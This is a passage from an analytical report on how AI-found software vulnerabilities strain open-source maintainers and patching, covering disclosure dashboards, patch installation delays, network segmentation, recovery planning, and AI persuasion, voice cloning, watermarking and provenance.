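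Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because of Anthropic's own reports. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is quick for one flaw but a heavy burden for a project that has just received 20 reports.

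### Organisations repairing their own code

Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Mozilla could assign its own engineers to the work and put the patches in its next release.

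Companies used Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning customers' code, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Claude Security drafts each patch and a customer's engineer approves it (Anthropic, *Claude Security*), so companies don't have to wait for an outside volunteer.

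The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the tool found, how severe they were, or how many companies used it. If 1,000 companies took part, they patched about two flaws each.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, scanned 30,000 codebases between March and June, and that software automatically judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed. That is about 17 per codebase, which is plausible, but the count is OpenAI's own and the automatic check can be wrong. A finding might also be counted as fixed because a programmer deleted the code for some other reason.

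### Why volunteer maintainers are the constraint

More than 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies run open-source software, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), but some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none. A customer can demand a repair from a software company, but with an open-source project "there's no one you can call," Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget.

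Volunteer maintainers can fall further behind when reports become more accurate, because real flaws take time to fix. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and needs one hour to judge each report and four more to fix each real flaw. Ten reports take 14 hours if one is real and 42 hours if eight are.

Something like this happened to curl, a program and code library for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the library runs in 30 billion installations. At the start of 2026 he was still complaining about bad AI-written reports, and in May heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* noted that even Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the invented reports had practically gone by the autumn. The new problem was "high volume, high quality", which he called much harder. The maintainers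 had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. A report doesn't protect anyone if maintainers have no time to read it. It also starts the 90-day clock, so a maintainer who receives 50 reports on one day faces 50 deadlines at once. Slower reporting is still risky, however. In June the security company VulnCheck warned that attackers might find and use some of the same flaws while reports waited in Anthropic's queue.

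Other projects and programmes stopped taking reports for a while. In March, HackerOne paused a programme that pays people for finding bugs in open-source software, because bugs were being found faster than maintainers could deal with them. curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July, except through its paid support. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes the month as a great relief for the maintainers, who finally had time to review other people's improvements. No emergency came up, although he says he can't yet know whether attackers benefited.

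The reports kept coming after July. On 26 October curl stopped handling low- and medium-severity flaws privately and asked people to report them in public. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so only a small minority are now handled privately. Stenberg hopes more people will help with the work. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, and says the project saw no way to avoid this.

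### Later results and the dispute over them

Anthropic also had trouble keeping up. In October it said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. This removes the delay at Anthropic by shifting work to maintainers.

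curl signed up and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Its maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that the suggested change would have created the vulnerability. If the question is whether the scanner found something worth fixing, it was right 91 per cent of the time. If the question is whether it found a vulnerability, it was right 11 per cent of the time. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

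But the same scanner had already found a flaw that curl rated high, only the third since 2021. Stenberg explains that it could have let a malicious server run code on the computer of somebody uploading a file, although he thought a successful attack unlikely. The project released its next version a few weeks early to fix it. Somebody still has to read the 44 trivial reports as well, although one such discovery may well justify that work.

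By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed more repairs than in May and a much larger backlog.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Reported but not known to be patched** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws in the May column, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November. The 90 days had run out for all of them by then, so pending deadlines could no longer explain the missing patches, though unannounced fixes and duplicate reports could explain some.

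Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, the most persistent outside critic, follows the public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes on 8 September, about a week after Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights ended the buffer for this kind of capability. Another 2,096 findings had been reported to maintainers but had no listed fix, so the ledger showed repairs for fewer than one in ten of the reported flaws.

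In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called the November numbers "damning". He found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the ledger had grown by 4,613. He traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to Anthropic. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers had not heard of most of them. The 217 is also well below the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard and half the number of CVE records he traced himself, so the ledger probably misses many repairs. The rarity of attacks could mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals, but it could also mean that early repair worked.

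Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore suggest that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, and its reported totals fell in November when it removed the duplicates. Garrity treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, which does not fit this definition.

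His doubts about Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent are better founded. The outside firms decide what counts as a true positive, and they include duplicates and flaws that the maintainer may never fix. The curl results show how far a maintainer's judgement can differ from a finder's, although only Anthropic's scanner had checked those 45 reports beforehand. The patch count is a better measure of progress, as Anthropic acknowledges, though it doesn't show whether users have installed the patches.

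OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on helping with repairs. Under its Patch the Planet initiative, OpenAI pays security researchers to check the model's findings and work with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the researchers found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 projects. By June, more than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part.

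A maintainer can review a good patch faster than they can write one, but review still takes time, and Stenberg found that most of the suggested patches from Anthropic needed human work. In November OpenAI announced that a newer model had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. OpenAI had also prepared patches for Linux, but OpenAI's figures are counts of findings and proposals, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 629 completed patches.

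### Signs that finding has outrun repairing

The clearest sign is a growing number of flaws that maintainers know about and haven't patched. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week and its total of patches by about 23. At that rate, with no new reports at all, maintainers would need

4,458 ÷ 23 ≈ 194 weeks

to clear the backlog, or nearly four years. That is a pessimistic estimate, because some of the reports are false alarms or describe flaws that nobody needs to fix, but most of the error would have to lie there for the backlog to be manageable.

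Confirmed flaws can also queue up before they are reported to maintainers. In May, Anthropic had not yet disclosed 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 of its findings valid, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic (2026) says many confirmed bugs were still waiting because of limited capacity.

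Finders under this pressure tend to leave the checking to maintainers. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, 3,225 of them without review by an outside firm. Skipping that review is reasonable when a maintainer has asked for raw findings and has the staff to assess them. But if the same maintainers then ask for a slower pace, close their inbox for a month or start handling flaws in public, that is a warning sign.

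Two unrelated teams reporting the same unpatched flaw, as happened with PHP, is a more urgent sign, because an attacker may find it too. Another scan would mostly add to the 4,458, so a developer in that position should move its people from scanning to writing and reviewing patches, starting with the confirmed flaws rated high or critical.

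## Installing repairs and protecting systems that cannot be repaired

Once maintainers finish a patch, the people who run the software have to install it, and the number of patches is growing. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing. Someone who falls behind can be worse off than before the patch came out, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

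### How a patch helps attackers

An attacker can find the flaw that a patch repairs by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. That used to take a specialist days or weeks. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it without source code, using only the compiled programs that users receive. With the model's safeguards off, OpenAI's Codex agent built a working attack on two of 20 tasks from the old version alone, and on five when it also had the patched version. With so few tasks, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When the researchers turned on standard protections that software makers can build into their programs, the agent repeated only two of 20 earlier successes.

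The danger lasts longest where a repair has to pass through several suppliers. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel, and a fix to Linux is public well before it reaches a phone. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started from 152 publicly fixed Linux flaws, and their agents produced working attacks on Android for 17. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and cost $321. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. That median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone and excludes fixes that had not arrived by the end of the study, so the true delay is probably longer. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's own security bulletins.

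A phone's owner can't shorten those 181 days, and many businesses can't shorten their own wait for fixes either. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) notes that Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people use, and sometimes take more than half a year because somebody overlooked them.

Attackers who watch open-source projects can also learn of flaws before users do. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with a fix on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In 97.1 per cent of cases, the fix appeared there before the flaw was published in the CVE list, by a median of 18 days. During that time, an attacker could study the fix while most users did not know they needed it.

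This is not a reason to withhold patches, because without a patch everyone stays exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. Publishing lowers the total risk if enough people install the patch quickly, but it moves some of the remaining risk onto those who can't.

### How soon attacks come

Google's threat researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days in 2018, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began before the patch was released. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, concludes that this now happens "routinely".

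That conclusion needs some care because a few extreme cases can move an average a long way. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws five days after each is patched, and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, although nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks began. The measure also covers only flaws that somebody has attacked. TechInformed reports that Google counted 90 flaws in 2025 that attackers used before a patch was available, up from 78 the year before.

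Most disclosed flaws have no confirmed attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed attacks in 2025, and an exploitation rate of 0.8 per cent of disclosures. For flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the median time to listing fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Flaws are listed only after they have been attacked, so the actual warning before the first attack was shorter. Rapid7 sells security services, which gives it a reason to stress urgency.

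These few flaws cause a great deal of damage. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of breaches, more than by any other route. Mandiant (2026) found 32 per cent. The similar results are more credible because the samples are so different. Verizon combined more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, while Mandiant used its own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably overrepresent large victims.

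AI may not have caused much of the rise in exploitation yet. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with patches than on AI. But Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents only up to 31 October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### How long installation takes

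Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the US catalogue. Part of that analysis used over a billion records from the security company Qualys, which Abbasi (2026) describes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) used a very different sample. It tracked internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine, and checked whether their operators had upgraded past the versions affected by five sets of flaws.

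| Dataset | What it counts | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verizon** | Known exploited flaws across an organisation | 26% fully fixed in 2025, down from 38%; median time to a full fix 43 days, up from 32 | Organisations that pay for scanning probably patch faster than others |
| **Abbasi** | Each affected machine separately | 35% still open 28 days after listing, up from 27%; about 9% in a long tail with no fix in sight | The same, and large organisations count for more |
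| ***Ollama in the Wild*** | Internet addresses running an outdated version | 0.43–2.90% upgraded in place; 30–65% disappeared | Many are probably experiments that nobody looks after |

The first two rows describe people who are trying to install repairs. Abbasi reports that organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, and that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of flaws to close, counted machine by machine, grew by 78 per cent to 527 million. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the same trend for a typical organisation, which had 16 known exploited flaws to deal with, up from 11.

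The nine-day and 43-day figures are compatible, since the first is for one machine and the second presumably runs until an organisation has fixed its last one. Most flaws are only partly repaired. *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), the security company Zafran's summary of the full Verizon report, reports that 16 per cent were not repaired at all, up from 12. Since 26 per cent were fully fixed, the remaining 58 per cent were fixed on some machines and left open on others.

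Both datasets probably make repairs look faster than they usually are, because they cover flaws with known attacks, which sensible administrators fix first. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) quotes an average of 243 days, far longer than Verizon's median of 43, but much of the gap may come from a minority of very old flaws, which raise an average and hardly affect a median.

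The Ollama servers show what happens when nobody works to get patches installed. Owners of old versions mostly switched the server off or moved it to another address, and the study couldn't tell which. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses, depending on the flaw, were already running a version older than the fix when they first appeared. Publishing a patch therefore doesn't guarantee that the number of vulnerable machines will fall.

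### A simple model of exposure

A simple model shows how much faster installation would help. Its figures are illustrative. Suppose that owners never patch a tenth of their systems, and that the rest have a half-life of *h* days, meaning that half of those still unpatched get the patch in each period of *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is

exposed(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(t/h)

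| Days since the patch | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 15 days | Half-life of 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 13% |
| 28 | 57% | 35% | 10% |
| 60 | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| 180 | 11% | 10% | 10% |

If attackers take 60 days to build an attack, patching twice as fast roughly halves the number of victims they can find. If they take five days, it only reduces the share of systems still vulnerable from 90 per cent to 81. Asking staff to do the same work twice as quickly in response to AI therefore mainly prepares an organisation for the slower attackers of a few years ago. A one-day half-life, meaning that half the remaining vulnerable systems are patched each day, would help a great deal, but almost no organisation can achieve it while patches wait for approval meetings and weekend maintenance.

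The tenth of systems that is never patched makes up a growing share of the systems still exposed. It becomes the majority after about 95 days with a 30-day half-life, and after about 48 days with a 15-day half-life. From then on, faster patching achieves little, and the money should go to protecting systems that won't get the patch.

The 15-day column happens to match Abbasi's figure for day 28. It fits the first week less well, since Zafran reports 60 to 70 per cent still open on day seven and the model gives 75. Real organisations seem to fix the easy machines quickly and then slow down. The reported figures also count from the day a flaw enters the government catalogue, which may be well after the patch is released.

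The model leaves out several things that would raise the risk. It omits attacks that come before the patch, and supplier delays like those that left Pixel phones exposed for months. It treats every machine alike, although a forgotten server facing the internet is far more dangerous than an office printer. It also covers only one flaw. If an organisation has 16 flaws and each is independently 90 per cent likely to be closed, the chance that all are closed is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent. However, the model also leaves out the fact that most flaws are never attacked, which lowers the risk.

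Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who got in before the patch was installed. Someone who used the flaw on day 3 may still have access on day 60, when the dashboard shows the machine as fixed.

### Why hospitals had not installed the WannaCry patch

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 remains the standard example of damage that an available repair didn't prevent. WannaCry encrypted files on Windows computers, demanded a ransom and spread from machine to machine by itself. Fifty-nine days earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

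Old equipment explained part of the problem. Some scanners had a built-in, obsolete version of Windows that the hospital couldn't update because the supplier maintained the machines. A supplier may take months to approve a change to a medical device, and a hospital that makes the change without approval may lose its support contract.

Elsewhere the obstacles to patching were more ordinary. Hospital staff have good reason to test a patch before installing it, because an update that stops the laboratory system from sending results can also harm patients. Installing it often means restarting a system that a ward uses all night. Few people can do this work, and they also reset passwords and repair printers. NHS Digital, which ran national IT services, had alerted trusts to the flaw, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether the trusts had acted.

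Anthropic advises organisations to shorten their testing. That is good advice for a system that staff can quickly return to its previous version, but riskier for one that controls an infusion pump. Suppose one patch in 200 breaks something important. A hospital that tests and installs patches in monthly batches can probably catch most of the failures. If it instead installs one untested patch every night, as the Cleveland technology chief thought might happen, it should expect nearly two breakdowns a year. That may well be acceptable, but the hospital needs enough staff to handle them.

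### Automatic updates

Automatic updating removes the most work, because it turns installation from a social adaptation into a technical fix. The last column of the model illustrates the gain, with an exposed share of 13 per cent by day five instead of 81 or 90. Anthropic also asks software makers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with users who run software with known flaws.

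The risk is that a faulty update also reaches everyone. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and people had to repair many of them by hand. A supplier can limit the damage by updating a small share of machines first and checking whether they fail. Waiting a few hours adds little risk if an attacker needs days to mount an attack. Attackers can also break into the supplier and hide their own code in an update, as they did with the network-management company SolarWinds in 2020.

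Automatic updates shorten only the last step, which is installing the fix. A Pixel phone can do this overnight, but it had to wait 181 days for a fix to become available.

### Compulsory deadlines

Where installation still needs a human decision, a government can set a deadline. Since 2021, US federal civilian agencies have had to fix flaws listed in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within a set time, usually weeks. They also had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes there was no penalty for missing a deadline.

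Evidence on the directive's effect is limited. Tenable (2025), a company that sells vulnerability scanning, tracked how quickly organisations fixed a flaw in Cisco equipment that spies had exploited. Federal agencies had seven days to fix it. Organisations in the government sector took 116 days on average, which still put them among the three fastest industries. This suggests that a seven-day deadline doesn't lead to repairs within seven days across a sector. The figure doesn't measure federal compliance, because the sector probably includes bodies that the directive doesn't bind, and an average can hide many prompt repairs.

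Zafran quotes Verizon's finding that the share of flaws fixed in the first week "barely moved" despite three years of better tools and pressure from mandates. But most of the 13,000 organisations were under no federal deadline, so the finding is better evidence about voluntary effort than about compulsion. A fair test of compulsion would compare how quickly agencies and similar organisations outside the directive fix the same flaw.

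On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which issues the directives, replaced the old rules. CISA (2026) described the aim as rapid repair of high-risk flaws "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities". The deadline now depends on four questions, which Inside Privacy sets out:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
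- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack
- whether the attacker would gain partial or total control

CISA gives federal civilian agencies three days to patch a vulnerability if every answer in the risk assessment indicates high danger, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled upgrade.

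Permission to defer repairs is the more useful half of the directive, because an agency whose workload grows by 78 per cent in a year without more staff can fix the worst flaws within three days only by postponing others. The weak point is the catalogue, because a flaw is added only after someone has noticed an attack. Abbasi finds that the organisations with the best records don't wait for the listing. In 2025 they and others patched 63.7 million instances before the flaw was listed, 30 per cent more than a year earlier, but the load had grown faster, so this was only 12.1 per cent of the total.

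Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, so there is no record yet of how well they met them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory from the same date, so some of the agencies' suppliers must comply too.

Agencies can also extend a deadline by removing a system from the internet, which Inside Privacy points out can move it to a slower tier. Tenable calculates that this would shift 76.7 per cent of flaws from the compressed deadlines to the deferral tier. Tenable sells software for finding exposed systems, and its count gives rare and common flaws equal weight. Even so, an agency with an old server that has no reason to face the internet should disconnect it before rushing to patch it.

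### Keeping attackers away from unpatched systems

Some systems will not get a patch in time, whatever the deadline. Healey expects AI-driven defences to leave out medical devices, satellites, home routers and much industrial equipment. He also describes an extreme way to protect unpatched systems, which is to disconnect them from the internet. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet within ten minutes. It hit the investment bank where he worked, and the bank cut off its internet access for a week while staff patched. He put the total impact at millions of dollars.

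Segmentation is a planned and much milder version of the same idea. Administrators divide a network into zones and allow only the traffic that each zone needs. An old scanner, for example, might only be able to send images to one server. An intruder who reaches a receptionist's computer then can't attack the scanner directly, and one who compromises the scanner can't easily reach other machines. The National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls facing the internet would have protected NHS organisations from WannaCry even if they had not patched their systems.

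Segmentation requires an accurate list of which devices communicate with each other, and few hospitals have one. It also weakens over time. For example, someone may open a route for an afternoon so that a supplier can service a scanner remotely, and the route may still be open two years later. Even the better-defended network that AISI built for its tests had a misconfigured router. Real networks have similar mistakes, so administrators need to test the barriers regularly by trying to cross them.

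Anthropic recommends other general controls for the same reason. These include requiring a second proof of identity at login, closing unnecessary services and keeping full logs, none of which depends on a particular patch. The logs need to go back far enough to cover long intrusions. Kutscher reports that some spies stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, whereas many organisations keep records for only 90.

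### Taking the worst outcomes out of digital reach

Segmentation can fail, and at a power station or waterworks the consequences may be too serious for the operator to rely on it. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory specialising in nuclear energy, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for such cases. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (Steffenson), the laboratory's portfolio manager for this work describes the operator's three tasks, which are to identify the functions that must not fail, trace exactly how the organisation delivers them, and change the design so that a digital attack can't cause the most catastrophic failures.

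For example, a water pump could burst a main if somebody ran it at full pressure. An ordinary security programme is meant to keep attackers away from the pump's controller. Under the engineering approach, designers assume that attackers will reach the controller, and add a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure regardless of what the controller does. An attacker can then still stop the pump but can't burst the main.

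Unlike a patch, the valve protects against flaws that nobody has found and models that nobody has released, so its value doesn't fall as AI improves. It needs maintenance, but not a new decision every time a software maker issues an advisory.

Steffenson argues that redesign has also become more competitive on cost, because it is a one-time investment while spending on monitoring and incident response keeps rising. He offers no figures or case data, and his laboratory promotes the method. His argument is most convincing for new plants and equipment already due for replacement. Adding valves to thousands of old sites would be slow and expensive, and valves cannot protect patients' records from theft. An operator should probably start by redesigning against the two or three failures that could kill people, and rely on ordinary security for the rest.

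### Working by hand and recovering

When an attack stops the computers, people may be able to continue working without them. A nurse can use a paper drug chart, and a water engineer can open a valve by hand. Both need to have practised, and both work more slowly than the computers. A fallback plan therefore has to specify how much work the organisation can do by hand and what it will postpone.

WannaCry showed why organisations need to rehearse their response plans. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local NHS organisations, according to the National Audit Office. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Many staff had no email, because the attack had disabled it or they had shut it down as a precaution, so they used personal phones and WhatsApp.

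Organisations usually recover from an attack by restoring backups, and criminals now attack those backups first. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data and demands payment, was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups attacked backup systems, the systems that manage logins, and those that run many virtual computers on one machine. Victims who lose all of these have to pay the ransom or rebuild their systems. He advises keeping backups outside the organisation's normal login system, in storage that nobody can alter.

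A backup that survives an attack may still contain the intruder's means of access. In Mandiant's cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days. A hospital that restores last week's backup could therefore let the attacker back in, so it also needs older backups and a way to check them before reconnecting. A useful rehearsal starts with the login system down and the newest backup under suspicion, and measures how many hours pass before ward staff can look up a patient's allergies.

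The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows what those hours can be worth. The company shut down its systems at the start of September and began a phased restart of production in early October. It recorded £196 million in exceptional costs from the incident for the quarter to the end of September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major incidents, used a model to estimate the total cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. That total covers more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

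Lost production accounted for most of that. The centre estimated that the carmaker itself lost about £108 million for each week its British plants were idle. At that rate, shortening one such stoppage by a week would cover two decades of a rehearsal programme costing £5 million a year. The company's suppliers, who had no control over how quickly it recovered, would have gained too.

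## Changing procedures where there is no flaw to repair

Patches, network barriers and backups protect computers, but a caller who imitates a finance director's voice and asks a clerk to send money doesn't have to break into a computer. The clerk has the authority to pay, the bank carries out a valid instruction, and every machine works as intended. The caller exploits the clerk's trust, which no software update can remove, and a firm couldn't function if its staff trusted nobody's instructions.

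In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and afterwards sent about $25 million in 15 transfers. The employee stopped suspecting fraud because seeing and hearing colleagues had always been good enough evidence before.

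### How persuasive and how lifelike AI has become

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Software randomly paired each person with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

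The researchers gave the human experts a good chance to perform well. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
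| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, but false claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

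The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is fairly reassuring about a conversation held long before an election, but much less so about fraud, because a scammer needs the victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

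The experiments don't measure fraud directly. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving 21 pence to a real charity is very different from sending one's savings to a criminal. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results cover only text, and that people may respond differently to a friend or a doctor they already trust.

Voice cloning lets a scammer exploit some of that trust. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. They were listening carefully to recordings in a study, which is easier than judging a voice during a call from someone who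 sounds like your daughter and says she has been arrested.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to whatever its model produces. In text, the simplest method uses the fact that a model can usually choose between several suitable words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, green and red, in a different way at each step, and the model leans towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a text of *n* words contains *g* green ones, the detector calculates

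z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which shows how far the count lies from the half that ordinary writing would give. A 200-word text with 130 green words has a *z* of about 4.2, which chance would produce less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word text with the same proportion, 13 green words, has a *z* of about 1.3, and chance would produce a count that high about once in eight. So the method can work well on an essay, but it is nearly useless on a short message asking someone to change a supplier's bank details.

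Pictures and sound have more room for a hidden pattern than text does. Google said in 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark on more than 10 billion pieces of content, but that figure reflects one company's use and doesn't cover other developers' models. Someone running an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off, and people can remove a text watermark by having a second model reword the text.

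A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a suspicious message is genuine. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 voice messages claiming to come from a director are fakes, and that the fraudsters avoid or remove the watermark in nine of the ten. Nine of the 999 unmarked messages are then fakes, so the missing mark lowers the chance that a message is fake only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Watermarks are more useful for catching people who had no reason to hide them, such as a student or a careless advertiser.

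### Signed records of origin

Provenance records are meant to show that a file is genuine. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It also calculates a fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret key. If someone later changes a pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a person checking the file can see that it has changed since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake video.

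The bigger problem is that most files have no provenance record, and many that do lose it when they are shared. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see it. Screenshots also lose the record. As long as most genuine photographs are unsigned, people cannot sensibly treat a photograph as suspect just because it has no signature.

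Within a closed group, a missing signature could be a good reason to reject a picture. For example, an insurer could accept damage photographs only from its own signing app. This works because the insurer has changed its claims procedure, and a similar change isn't possible on most of the public internet.

### Detectors and the liar's dividend

A detector looks for traces that AI tools leave behind, such as odd frequencies in a voice, so it doesn't need the forger's cooperation. But it learns from existing fakes and may miss the traces of a newer tool. The leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that circulated online during 2024, than on older laboratory collections. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as trained forensic analysts.

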